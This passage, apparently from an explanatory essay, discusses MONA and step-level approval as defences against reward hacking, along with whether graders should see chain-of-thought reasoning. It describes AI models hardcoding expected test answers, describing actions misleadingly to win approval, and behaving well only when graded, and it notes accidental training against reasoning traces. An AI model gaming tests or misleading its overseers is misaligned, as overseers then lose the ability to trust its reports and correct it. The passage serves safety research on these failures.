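MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming environment, a model could write a program that contains the expected answer to each test. It could also describe an action misleadingly to win approval. The steps therefore have to be short enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Letting the agent optimise over several steps can make up for poor approval feedback, but longer horizons also made reward hacking more likely in Camera Dropbox.

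### Conduct on steps that nobody grades

The safety argument also requires good conduct to transfer. A developer may grade every step in training, but the model will later work in situations where nobody grades its steps. It might have learned to solve problems honestly, or it might have learned only to produce the kinds of steps its overseer approves.

Neither Lightman and colleagues nor Farquhar and colleagues tested this directly. Lightman's group didn't train the generator on step feedback. Farquhar's group trained and tested its agents in the same environments, and the applications with altered nationalities were otherwise identical to training examples. Their results show that the MONA model ignored nationality on that task, but don't show whether it would avoid hidden signals on an unfamiliar one.

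Zhang, Neubig and Yue's artificial reasoning problems provide some indirect evidence, because their tests included longer problems and unfamiliar stories. But calculating correctly in a new story is very different from behaving honestly as an agent with a new opportunity to cheat.

There are also theoretical reasons for doubt, since MONA removes an incentive during training but doesn't guarantee what the trained model will do. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model with a stable enough character might pursue reward hacks that RL never encouraged. *MONA three month later* also acknowledges that MONA doesn't directly address goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits the training tasks but leads to unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

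In a direct test, researchers would train one group of agents with step approval and another with outcome rewards until both succeed equally often. They would then give both groups new tasks with opportunities to cheat and no step approval. They could also continue training on outcomes alone to see how quickly the earlier behaviour disappears.

### Should graders see the reasoning?

Rewarding a model for how its written reasoning looks can make that reasoning a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI states that its automated graders don't see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. This is close to the opposite of what Lightman and colleagues proposed. Developers can still grade the model's actions and the final solution it presents.

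Keeping the reasoning away from the reward has proved difficult. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function when it trained Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI has also accidentally graded the chain of thought in some of its training. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which presents evidence that the reasoning remained useful for monitoring.

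A drawback of hiding the reasoning from graders is that outcome rewards can reinforce correct answers reached by unsound steps, such as the lucky 7 × 2 = 14 in the fraction problem. When Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models, outcome labels that required every step to be correct worked better than labels based only on the final answer. They attribute the difference to solutions with correct answers and incorrect reasoning. The experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how much such solutions would harm a model trained with RL.

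The problem is probably small for competition mathematics, where flawed reasoning seldom leads to a correct answer, and larger for tasks whose answers are easy to guess. For those tasks, a developer could grade the steps in the solution shown to the user without grading the chain of thought. This would catch the lucky multiplication if the model included it in the solution, but it would miss a guess that the model followed with a sound explanation.
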